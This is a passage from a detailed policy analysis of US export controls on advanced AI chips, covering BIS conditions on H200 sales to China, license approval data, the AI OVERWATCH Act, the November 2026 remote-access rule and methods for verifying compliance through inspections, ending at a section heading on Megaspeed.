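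BIS has good reason to license American operators faster, but their nationality is a poor reason to publish no security conditions. BIS could require every listed company to identify its sites, keep control of its systems and logs, report its largest customers and admit inspectors. Those duties would require few changes from the eight US companies if they already run their data centers this way. They would also let a smaller company qualify by showing that its sites are secure.

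## Conditions on H200 sales to China

Until January 2026, BIS refused by default to license advanced AI chips for China. It then agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case if the exporter met a list of conditions. In the UAE, US officials could rely on a friendly government and on American operators they could punish in the US. They had neither in China, so they had to rely much more on the conditions.

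### Which chips and which buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit matters because a chip running a large model spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory.

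The H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, the same as the H100, but has more and faster memory. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have drawn the limit just above it. Nvidia's GB300, at about 60,000, is well above the limit. The Straits Times' *US set to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip China could legally buy.

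The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for transfers within China, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. The presumption also still applies to Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau. Alibaba would therefore have a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Hangzhou than for the same chips in Malaysia. This is odd on security grounds, since US officials could probably visit a site in Malaysia more easily.

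### Who vouches for each condition

The exporter makes the certifications to BIS but relies on the buyer for most of the information about the site and its users. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters about the legal risk of certifying so much.

| Condition | Who vouches for it | What could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance within the limits | Independent US laboratory | The test, before the chips leave the United States |
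| Adequate US supply | Exporter | Order books and factory contracts |
| Sales to China at most half of US sales | Exporter | Sales and customs records |
| No military or weapons use | Exporter | Ownership records, site visits and computing logs in China |
| Customer screening by the buyer | Buyer, through the exporter | The buyer's customer files |
| List of remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | Account, payment and access records |
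| Limits on sharing trained models | Buyer, through the exporter | Training logs and file-transfer records |
| Physical security | Exporter, using the buyer's information | A site visit |

US officials can check the first three conditions without entering China. The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It tests a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' computing power, memory and connection speeds. This should stop an exporter from passing off a faster chip as an H200, but it doesn't control where the H200 goes next.

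The supply condition requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay US orders for any of its advanced chips, including newer models. The exporter must also show that it isn't using factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use a manufacturing process similar to the H200's, so Nvidia would need to show that its supplier had spare capacity.

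BIS calculates the 50 percent ceiling separately for each product, using aggregate TPP from the product's first US shipment to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers by that date, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The US total does not fall when American customers move on to newer chips. The ceiling helps keep the number of H200s in China below the number in the United States, but it does not limit how many one Chinese company can buy.

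The other conditions concern what happens after delivery. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Neither those users nor companies on the Entity List may access the chips remotely. BIS did not mention the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, so a company on that list can still qualify.

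The buyer has to describe how it screens customers, and the exporter has to describe the site's physical security. BIS set no minimum standard for either. It asked for less detail about sites in China than it had a year earlier about approved data centers in friendly countries, where it specified how quickly guards must answer an alarm.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list every intended customer that is in, or has an ultimate parent in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean nearly every customer. The list also goes out of date as soon as the company signs up a new customer.

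A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission before giving undisclosed users the weights of models trained on those chips. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s without permission. BIS could easily see that Alibaba had published the model but would struggle to prove which chips it was trained on, because Alibaba also has other chips.

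BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but does not explain how it would do this in China. US officials need Beijing's cooperation to visit a site. Chinese law restricts companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement and requires them to assist the country's intelligence services. A cloud company might sincerely promise to keep the army off its servers but be unable to refuse an order to let it in. BIS did not require any assurance from the Chinese government, though the Trump administration had reportedly required one from Saudi Arabia.

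### The 25 percent payment

The US government also takes a 25 percent fee on the sales, which President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 when he said he would allow them, according to JD Supra. The government collects the fee through a separate tariff with the same performance thresholds as the BIS rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the tariff as a parallel measure. The BIS rule does not contain the fee, though press accounts often list it among the license conditions.

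The chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can charge the tariff. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and the exporter brings them into the United States and pays the 25 percent duty before they go on to China. The government probably charges an import duty because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

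Nvidia and AMD had agreed to a cruder version in August 2025, promising the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of weaker chips to China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected to "creative taxation schemes disguised as national security policy", according to AP's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue*.

He was right that the payment is not a security measure. A front company for the Chinese army can pay a duty as easily as a video game company can. A higher price might reduce orders slightly, but the government earns more with each sale it approves, which gives it a reason to approve more. The detour through the United States is useful only because the chips have to be there for testing.

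### Approvals and deliveries

Outsiders knew little about the licenses until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Commerce Department's data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 percent, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

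The approvals included 272,000 chips for four companies that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The table's figures come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

| Company | Chips requested | Chips approved | Date of current Pentagon listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
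| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | June 2026 |

The Pentagon had also named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026 but quickly withdrew that list, so officials could say that three of the four companies were not formally listed when BIS approved their chips. The fourth, Tencent, had been formally listed for about a year.

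BIS appears to have limited each buyer to 75,000 chips from each chipmaker. Tencent received approval for 75,000 from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD for a subsidiary. The Nvidia chips alone exceeded the AI Diffusion Framework's basic cap for all of India, which would have been 50,000 H100s over three years.

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS had approved. None had arrived by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In Nvidia's second quarter, H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue. They rose to $2.4 billion, or about 2.2 percent of data center revenue, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s, or 9 percent of the number BIS had approved from both companies by May.

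Nvidia then stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November and gave no reason, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Beijing was responsible for much of the gap before then. About ten companies had permission to buy by May, but they held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to the Reuters reporting summarized in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone might tamper with the chips during the stop in the United States that allowed Washington to test and tax them.

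The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy from domestic chipmakers. In December 2025, regulators were considering letting companies import H200s only if they also invested in Chinese chips. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

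Beijing let in so few H200s at first that the low volume of deliveries is poor evidence that the American conditions worked. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, pointed out that "Beijing still has to let them in", but few outsiders had expected China to limit imports this much. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, predicted before the sales began that China "would almost certainly accept" the H200 because it was better than any Chinese chip.

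### The case for selling and the case against

Administration officials saw H200 sales as a compromise, according to a person familiar with their thinking. They would keep Nvidia's newest chips from China, but they feared that selling nothing would help Huawei win the Chinese market. Kessler said that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, goes further, arguing that a complete ban forces Chinese companies to build better chips, while sales keep them dependent on American ones. Nvidia stands to gain from these sales, but his argument is worth taking seriously because Chinese engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips do find it harder to switch to Huawei's.

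The argument that H200 sales would make China dependent on US chips is weaker when Beijing controls the purchases. The Chinese government can let companies use H200s where domestic chips fall short while requiring them to keep buying from Huawei. China would then get the extra computing power without becoming very dependent. Dependence also requires large sales, but the security case for the BIS policy rests partly on limiting them.

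Critics say China's greatest shortage is computing power. David Feith notes in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. The Institute for Progress estimated that H200s would let Chinese developers build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, but at a higher cost.

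Critics also doubt that anyone can enforce the ban on military use. FDD (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military had sought to buy advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia has said the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips. McGuire called the share of approvals that went to listed military companies "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate New York Times investigation, which found that some approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

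Nvidia replied that its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", but its own statements show how little an exporter may know after a sale. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Under oath in December 2026, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, though not specifically Nvidia's, according to a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Those cases concerned smuggling rather than licensed H200s, but an exporter that cannot trace its chips through Southeast Asia will have at least as much trouble vouching for the customers of a cloud company in Shenzhen.

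The critics have the better argument on enforcement. BIS can count and test the chips before export, but it has no dependable way to find out who uses them. Supporting the sales therefore means accepting the risk that some of the computing power will reach the Chinese military.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Commerce can approve chip sales without consulting Congress. Eleven days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to change that. The original bill would require the government to notify Congress before approving the sale to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, and would give lawmakers 30 days to review the sale. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares this to how Congress oversees arms sales.

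Congress can block an arms sale with a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way. If chip sales followed the same procedure, lawmakers could rarely stop one the president wanted.

Advance notice would still be valuable. Mast published the license data six months after the last approvals it covered. With notice, members could have asked why Tencent qualified before BIS allowed it to buy 150,000 chips. W.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* reports that the bill would also have written the January rule's security provisions into law. A later administration then could not simply have dropped them.

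Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026 despite opposition from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump in favor of H200 sales, but that Mast's own advice was "the opposite". Industry groups lobbied against the bill and related chip bills, arguing that they would stifle innovation and help foreign competitors.

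By late November, lawmakers had rewritten the bill to permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The White House had contributed provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, and supporters hoped to pass the bill as part of the annual defense bill. Nvidia, which had long resisted tighter controls, signaled it might support some limits, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

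A ban would be easier to enforce than the January conditions, because a customs officer who found a banned chip on its way to China would not need to know who planned to use it. BIS would still have to rely on the buyer's promises for chips that remained legal to sell.

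## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's newest chips could often rent them from a data center in another country. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring a license for large rentals of this kind. The requirement is an "interim final rule", so it already binds companies even though BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act.

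### Why renting did not count as exporting

BIS advised in January 2009 that a company providing computing power over a network was not exporting anything, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a bank in Shanghai rented a server in Singapore, it received the results of its calculations, but the server stayed in Singapore. The advice caused little trouble while most customers rented ordinary computers to run websites or store files, but it left a serious gap once the United States wanted to restrict computing power itself.

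On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework, BIS narrowed the advice slightly. It warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a license if the supplier knew that the provider would train AI models for companies from D:5 countries and that the models would help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier with no reason to suspect such a purpose could apparently still sell to a data center that mainly served Chinese customers.

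BIS also published advice that day on spotting diversion. According to the National Law Review, it told exporters to look closely at data centers with more than 10 megawatts of power. That is enough for several thousand H100s, many more than it takes to exceed the limit BIS set 18 months later.

### The test in section 744.24

The new control is in section 744.24 of the EAR. It concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A supplier needs a license to send covered chips to a foreign data center if it knows the site provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for such companies.

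No license exception applies, and American operators get no special treatment. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can approve a rental and attach conditions, such as a limit on the number of chips or a duty to keep usage logs. It still presumes it will refuse most applications to sell the same chips to the same Chinese companies. Being more lenient about rentals makes sense because an operator can close a customer's account in minutes, while a server shipped to Shenzhen is hard to recover.

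The National Law Review calculated how much hardware it takes to exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Suppose an operator has one data center in Tokyo and another in Osaka, and rents 400 H100s at each to the same Chinese group:

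**400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP at each site**

**2 × 6,332,800 = 12,665,600 TPP at both sites**

Each site is well below the threshold by itself. But if the sites are linked, the operator exceeds the threshold by 665,600 TPP and would have to take back 43 of the 800 chips to get below it again.

BIS considers data centers linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so sites in Tokyo and Osaka can count as linked even if the operator has no cable of its own between them. Many large cloud companies connect their sites this way so that customers can keep working if one site fails. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted-country customers. If the operator ran the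 two groups of 400 chips as independent services, it would have a good argument that they were not linked.

The calculation is less certain if the chips in Osaka go to a different Chinese group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS did not make clear whether operators must add together the amounts they provide to separate restricted customers. A cautious operator would add them, because the linked sites provide 12.7 million TPP to Chinese companies either way.

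TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect the total. A customer can use 700 H100s all year, or 6.1 million chip-hours, without exceeding the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it with 38,400. A limit on total chip-hours would have matched the amount of training more closely, but an operator would not have known at the start of an open-ended rental whether it needed a license.

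Section 744.24 does not apply to data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would therefore require a license under the section if the chips were in Tokyo, but not if they were in Virginia. American officials can at least inspect the Virginia site and demand its records. But the location of the chips matters little if the main danger is a Chinese developer training a powerful model.

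### Intermediaries and recommendation systems

The control applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-country company, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule simply by having another company rent the chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the preamble that this includes computing power a data center provides to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it.

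If a startup in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Tokyo to train a model for Alibaba, the rule clearly covers the rental. It is less clear how the rule applies if the startup trains its own model and sells access to thousands of businesses, including a Chinese retailer. Providing a model to the retailer is on BIS's list, but it would be unreasonable to count all 1,000 chips if the retailer accounts for 2 percent of the use. To justify a lower figure, the operator renting out the chips would need usage records that startups do not normally share with it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that both the operator and its customers may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

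BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content based on, for example, what a shopper has bought before. A Chinese clothing company could use 5,000 H100s in Tokyo to choose which dresses to show each visitor. The exception would not cover a system that also wrote product descriptions, because BIS excludes anything that generates new text, images or other content.

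The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier carried out. BIS can use these reports to identify large Chinese users, but not to verify what they are running. The exception therefore depends heavily on the operator's monitoring, because a chip used to rank dresses during the day can also help train a language model at night.

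BIS also contradicted itself about existing services. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) notes that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a license, while the regulation exempts them. The regulation should prevail, but an operator with thousands of chips at stake would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

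### What a chip seller has to find out

The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, but a supplier might still try to protect itself by asking no questions. BIS therefore expects the supplier to learn how the data center screens its customers and to be able to produce that information if BIS asks.

The screening has to establish whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country own or control any of the data center's customers, directly or indirectly. A server maker selling to an operator in Frankfurt must confirm that the operator is German and also find out how it checks who owns the companies renting its machines.

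If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The supplier can overcome the presumption by resolving the doubt before it ships, perhaps through an outside audit of the customer files. Otherwise it needs a license.

The presumption is a sensible way to deal with silence. The supplier and the operator both profit from the sale and can find out who will use the chips more easily than BIS can. The presumption also lets the supplier refuse delivery when the operator will not answer. It could be harsh on an honest operator that local privacy laws prevent from naming customers, so BIS should make clear that an independent audit is enough in such cases.

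The earlier program for approved data centers required operators to report their customers directly to BIS. Under the November rule, much of the same work falls to companies that sell chips. Suppliers lack BIS's power to inspect sites or impose penalties, but they can write conditions into their sales contracts, and operators can do the same with their own customers. Katten advises data center owners to ban restricted-country use and resale in their contracts, and to keep the right to audit customers and suspend or end their service. It also advises lenders to check for these risks before financing a data center.

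BIS can also require licenses in individual cases by informing a supplier that certain chips or recipients present an unacceptable risk. It could use this power against a suspicious data center before it had enough evidence that the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

### When the use changes after delivery

A data center might import chips for German customers and rent them to a Chinese company a month later. BIS treats this change as a "transfer (in-country)", a term that normally covers goods changing hands within a foreign country but can also cover a change in their use. The operator therefore needs authorization even if the chips never leave their rack.

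This duty applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that bought them secondhand. A supplier that ships without a license must warn the recipient about this duty, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains. An operator also can't avoid the rule by buying servers assembled in another country. The EAR often exempt foreign products with only a small share of US parts, but companies can't use that exemption when they know the chips are for a prohibited data center use.

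Under the BIS rule, a data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies must get a license within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it.

Some operators may be unable to meet the 90-day deadline. The government's usual time limit for a decision is also 90 days, and officials can pause it, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. It would have been fairer to let operators continue while BIS considered any application filed on time.

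BIS did not define "significant volume" for existing services, although WilmerHale thinks it probably meant the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS also did not say which prohibition these licenses would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is that an operator may "face future export restrictions", which would matter little to an operator that needs no more chips.

### Licenses for five more countries

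The second part of the rule requires suppliers to get a license to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for data centers with no Chinese customers. The first four had become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, despite having much smaller economies than most other leading buyers.

BIS decides these applications case by case. It considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors, Rescinds AI* (2026). A government can therefore help its companies get chips by supervising them more closely. A week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

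According to Katten, companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the country requirement if their suppliers report each shipment by the first business day of the following month. A supplier that delivers servers to Microsoft in Malaysia on 10 March must report them by the first business day of April. BIS therefore gets regular information about US operators' hardware in Malaysia, but it does not require such reports for the approved companies on its UAE list.

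The test in section 744.24 still applies under the exemption. If Microsoft's supplier knows that the Malaysian site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, the supplier still needs a license. But a Malaysian operator needs a license for its covered chips even if it serves only local hospitals. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in those five countries, whether or not their security is better.

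The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This power could deter operators from moving to the nearest country without a license requirement, but would also make it harder for honest companies to decide where to build.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this power clearly covers a foreign company providing a computing service. The firm points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through the cloud. BIS would have had less need for the bill if it were sure it already had this authority.

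The bill has some bipartisan support but has not become law. It will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first. They could also settle the question through the remote access provisions they were trying to add to the annual defense bill.

BIS has its strongest legal case when a supplier wants to ship new chips. Export law has long considered how the recipient will use the goods, so an exporter cannot send a machine tool to a factory that it knows will use the tool to make missiles. BIS can make a similar argument about a supplier sending chips to a data center that the supplier knows will serve a Chinese AI developer.

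The argument is weaker when a foreign operator already has the chips and signs up a new customer. BIS can say that the chips' end use has changed. The operator can reply that it is still using them to sell computing power and that the customer never takes possession of anything.

Courts may not resolve this question soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual procedures for challenging an agency's decisions, and a data center that needs a BIS license for its next order of chips has a strong reason not to sue. The question is more likely to reach a court if BIS tries to penalize an operator for a rental.

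### Deals that BIS says were already illegal

BIS maintains that its 2023 license requirement for chips "for" restricted-country companies always covered chips at a data center in another country if the restricted company bought them, even indirectly, or remotely used more than 50 percent of the site's computing power. BIS told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". The agency had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export, and its May 2025 warning concerned weapons and military intelligence. In the AI Diffusion Framework, BIS also moved the license requirement for the more powerful chips out of the section it had used in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. When BIS then stopped enforcing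 the framework, companies were unsure whether the requirement still applied.

On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that its license requirements for advanced chips cover exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, so an operator with Chinese tenants might have concluded that BIS would not restrict its business.

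BIS has a better case if a supplier filled a data center for a single Chinese tenant. Most people would naturally say those chips are "for" the tenant, and BIS had said in 2023 that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from training models on servers abroad. But an operator could not infer from the word "for" that 49 percent is legal and 51 percent is not.

The older control, as BIS interprets it, also gives very different results from the new one. In the table's scenario, a single Chinese company rents part of a data center filled with H100s.

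| Chips at the site | Chips the company rents | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | November 2026 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60 percent) | License needed | Below the threshold |
| 10,000 | 4,900 (49 percent) | Below 50 percent | License needed |

In early November 2026, Nvidia told data center operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The larger site in the table would comply, yet it provides the Chinese company with more than six times the computing power that the new rule allows without a license.

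BIS should pursue companies that lied about their customers or bought chips on behalf of a Chinese company. Penalties would be much harder to justify for operators that openly rented out computing power when the agency's own advice said they could.

### Whether the threshold is too low

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Framework would have let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power without a license. But that allowance was for buyers from countries not under the arms embargo. The framework would have applied a presumption of denial to Chinese companies, so its allowance is a poor guide to how much computing power they should be able to rent.

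A Chinese developer can do a lot with the computing power that BIS still permits. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections to other chips. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could match that in about five months. Experiments would take more hours, and newer leading models need much more training, but the threshold is not low if the goal is to keep Chinese developers from training capable models.

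The objection is more persuasive for ordinary businesses. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, but its majority owner is the Chinese group Geely. If Volvo rented five racks of B200s in Stockholm to develop driver-assistance software, the data center's supplier could need a license. BIS can approve harmless uses like this one, but the application still takes time. BIS will also need to review the fixed threshold regularly as chips get faster.

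### Shell companies and split rentals

A Chinese developer might rent chips through a company in Singapore with a local director and no obvious Chinese owner. BIS tried to prevent this by making suppliers look for indirect ownership and control. The National Law Review notes that BIS specifically wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

However, the screening duty does not quite match the license requirement. Suppose someone living in Shenzhen owns the Singapore company. The supplier is supposed to discover this, but the company is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent company in China, so the license requirement may not apply. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership. BIS should say so in the regulation, because a supplier that finds such an owner needs to know whether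 to apply for a license.

A developer could also divide its rentals among operators. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips, but each operator would provide only about 11.1 million TPP. This arrangement would work for running a finished model or doing hundreds of smaller experiments, but not well for one very large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange data. No single operator would see the total, and the reports that BIS requires on recommender systems and shipments to American companies would not reveal it either.

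Operators can spot many suspicious customers if they look. A new company with no employees that wants 700 H100s, pays through a Chinese affiliate and has all its users log in from Shenzhen is unlikely to be an ordinary Singapore startup. But an operator that wants the rent may settle for the ownership form the customer filled out, and some operators may be dishonest themselves. The US government has wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, according to The Vanguard USA. A dishonest operator won't give reliable answers about its customers, so BIS needs other ways to check who is using the chips.

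## How compliance is checked after delivery

Once a server reaches a data center in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, BIS has to find out whether it stays there and who uses it. The agency relies mainly on the operator's records and occasional visits. Since late 2025, Nvidia has also offered software that can estimate where its chips are.

### Records and chip counts

The most detailed reporting duties BIS has published were in its January 2025 standard for approved data centers, which it never enforced. The *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* in the Code of Federal Regulations required an operator to send BIS a count of its chips at each site every 1 February and 1 August. The operator had to include chips it had received but not yet installed, and account for any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

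Officials could then do some simple arithmetic:

**chips received − chips resold, moved away or scrapped = chips on site**

If exporters delivered 10,000 chips and the operator reported 350 sales and 150 failures, an inspector should find 9,500. BIS could also ask the buyers whether they received the 350 chips.

Apparently because of a drafting mistake, BIS required the operator to itemize installed chips only in the United States and the 18 listed allies. This left out Saudi Arabia, the UAE and most of the other places BIS was worried about. The operator did have to report its total computing power in those countries, but an inspector cannot tell from a total which chips to look for.

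Operators had to keep their compliance records for five years, show them to BIS on request and cooperate with audits of their files and buildings. They also had to tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. An operator that broke the rules could lose its approval in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it further licenses.

The main weakness was that the operator compiled the count itself. The yearly outside assessment covered the site's security controls, not the number of chips or the identity of its customers, so an operator with good security could have passed even if a hundred servers were missing.

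These duties ended with the data center program in November 2026. The EAR still require companies to keep records of export transactions for five years, but an invoice from 2026 does not show where a chip is in 2028. To require regular chip counts, BIS would have to write them into individual licenses.

### How many chips an inspector has to see

In an end-use check, US officials visit a recipient or make inquiries to verify that it has the goods and is using them as the license allows. BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in early 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that year that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year in the early 2020s, across every kind of product it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

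Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs records. An officer who took two minutes to find each chip and read its serial number would need more than 4,500 hours to check them all, or over two years of full-time work.

Fortunately, an inspector can check a random sample. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips but 100 are missing. Each chip on the list then has a 99 percent chance of being there, so the chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

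**1 − 0.99^(number of chips checked)**

The table shows how the chance of finding a gap depends on the number of missing chips.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance of finding a gap with 50 checks | Chance with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percent | 26 percent |
| 100 | 40 percent | 95 percent |
| 1,000 | More than 99 percent | More than 99.9 percent |

At two minutes each, 300 checks would take ten hours, which two officers could manage in a day. The size of the site makes little difference. If 1,000 chips were missing from a site of 100,000, a sample of 300 would work about as well. Sampling is much less useful against an operator that sells only a few servers.

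These figures apply if the inspector picks serial numbers from the shipping records and asks to see those chips. Picking racks at random would not reveal missing chips, because it samples only chips that are still in the building. The inspector should also read each serial number from the chip electronically, since smugglers can swap labels. A chip may be missing for an innocent reason, such as a repair, but the operator should have a record of that.

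### Why notice matters

A hundred chips fit in 13 servers of eight chips each, which one truck can carry. An operator that knew about an inspection two weeks ahead could bring missing servers back from another site in the same country, then send them away again after the inspectors left. Checking serial numbers would not reveal this, because the numbers would match.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like some nuclear inspections. This is right, but US officials have no general right to enter a building in Malaysia. They need the operator's consent and usually the host government's help, and arranging either can give the operator time to prepare. BIS could make access within, say, 48 hours a license condition, and get the host government to agree before the chips ship.

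Even a surprise visit shows only what was there that day. Tom's Hardware describes smuggling schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. Repeat visits make this riskier for smugglers, but BIS has too few officers to return to many sites often.

### What inspectors found at Megaspeed

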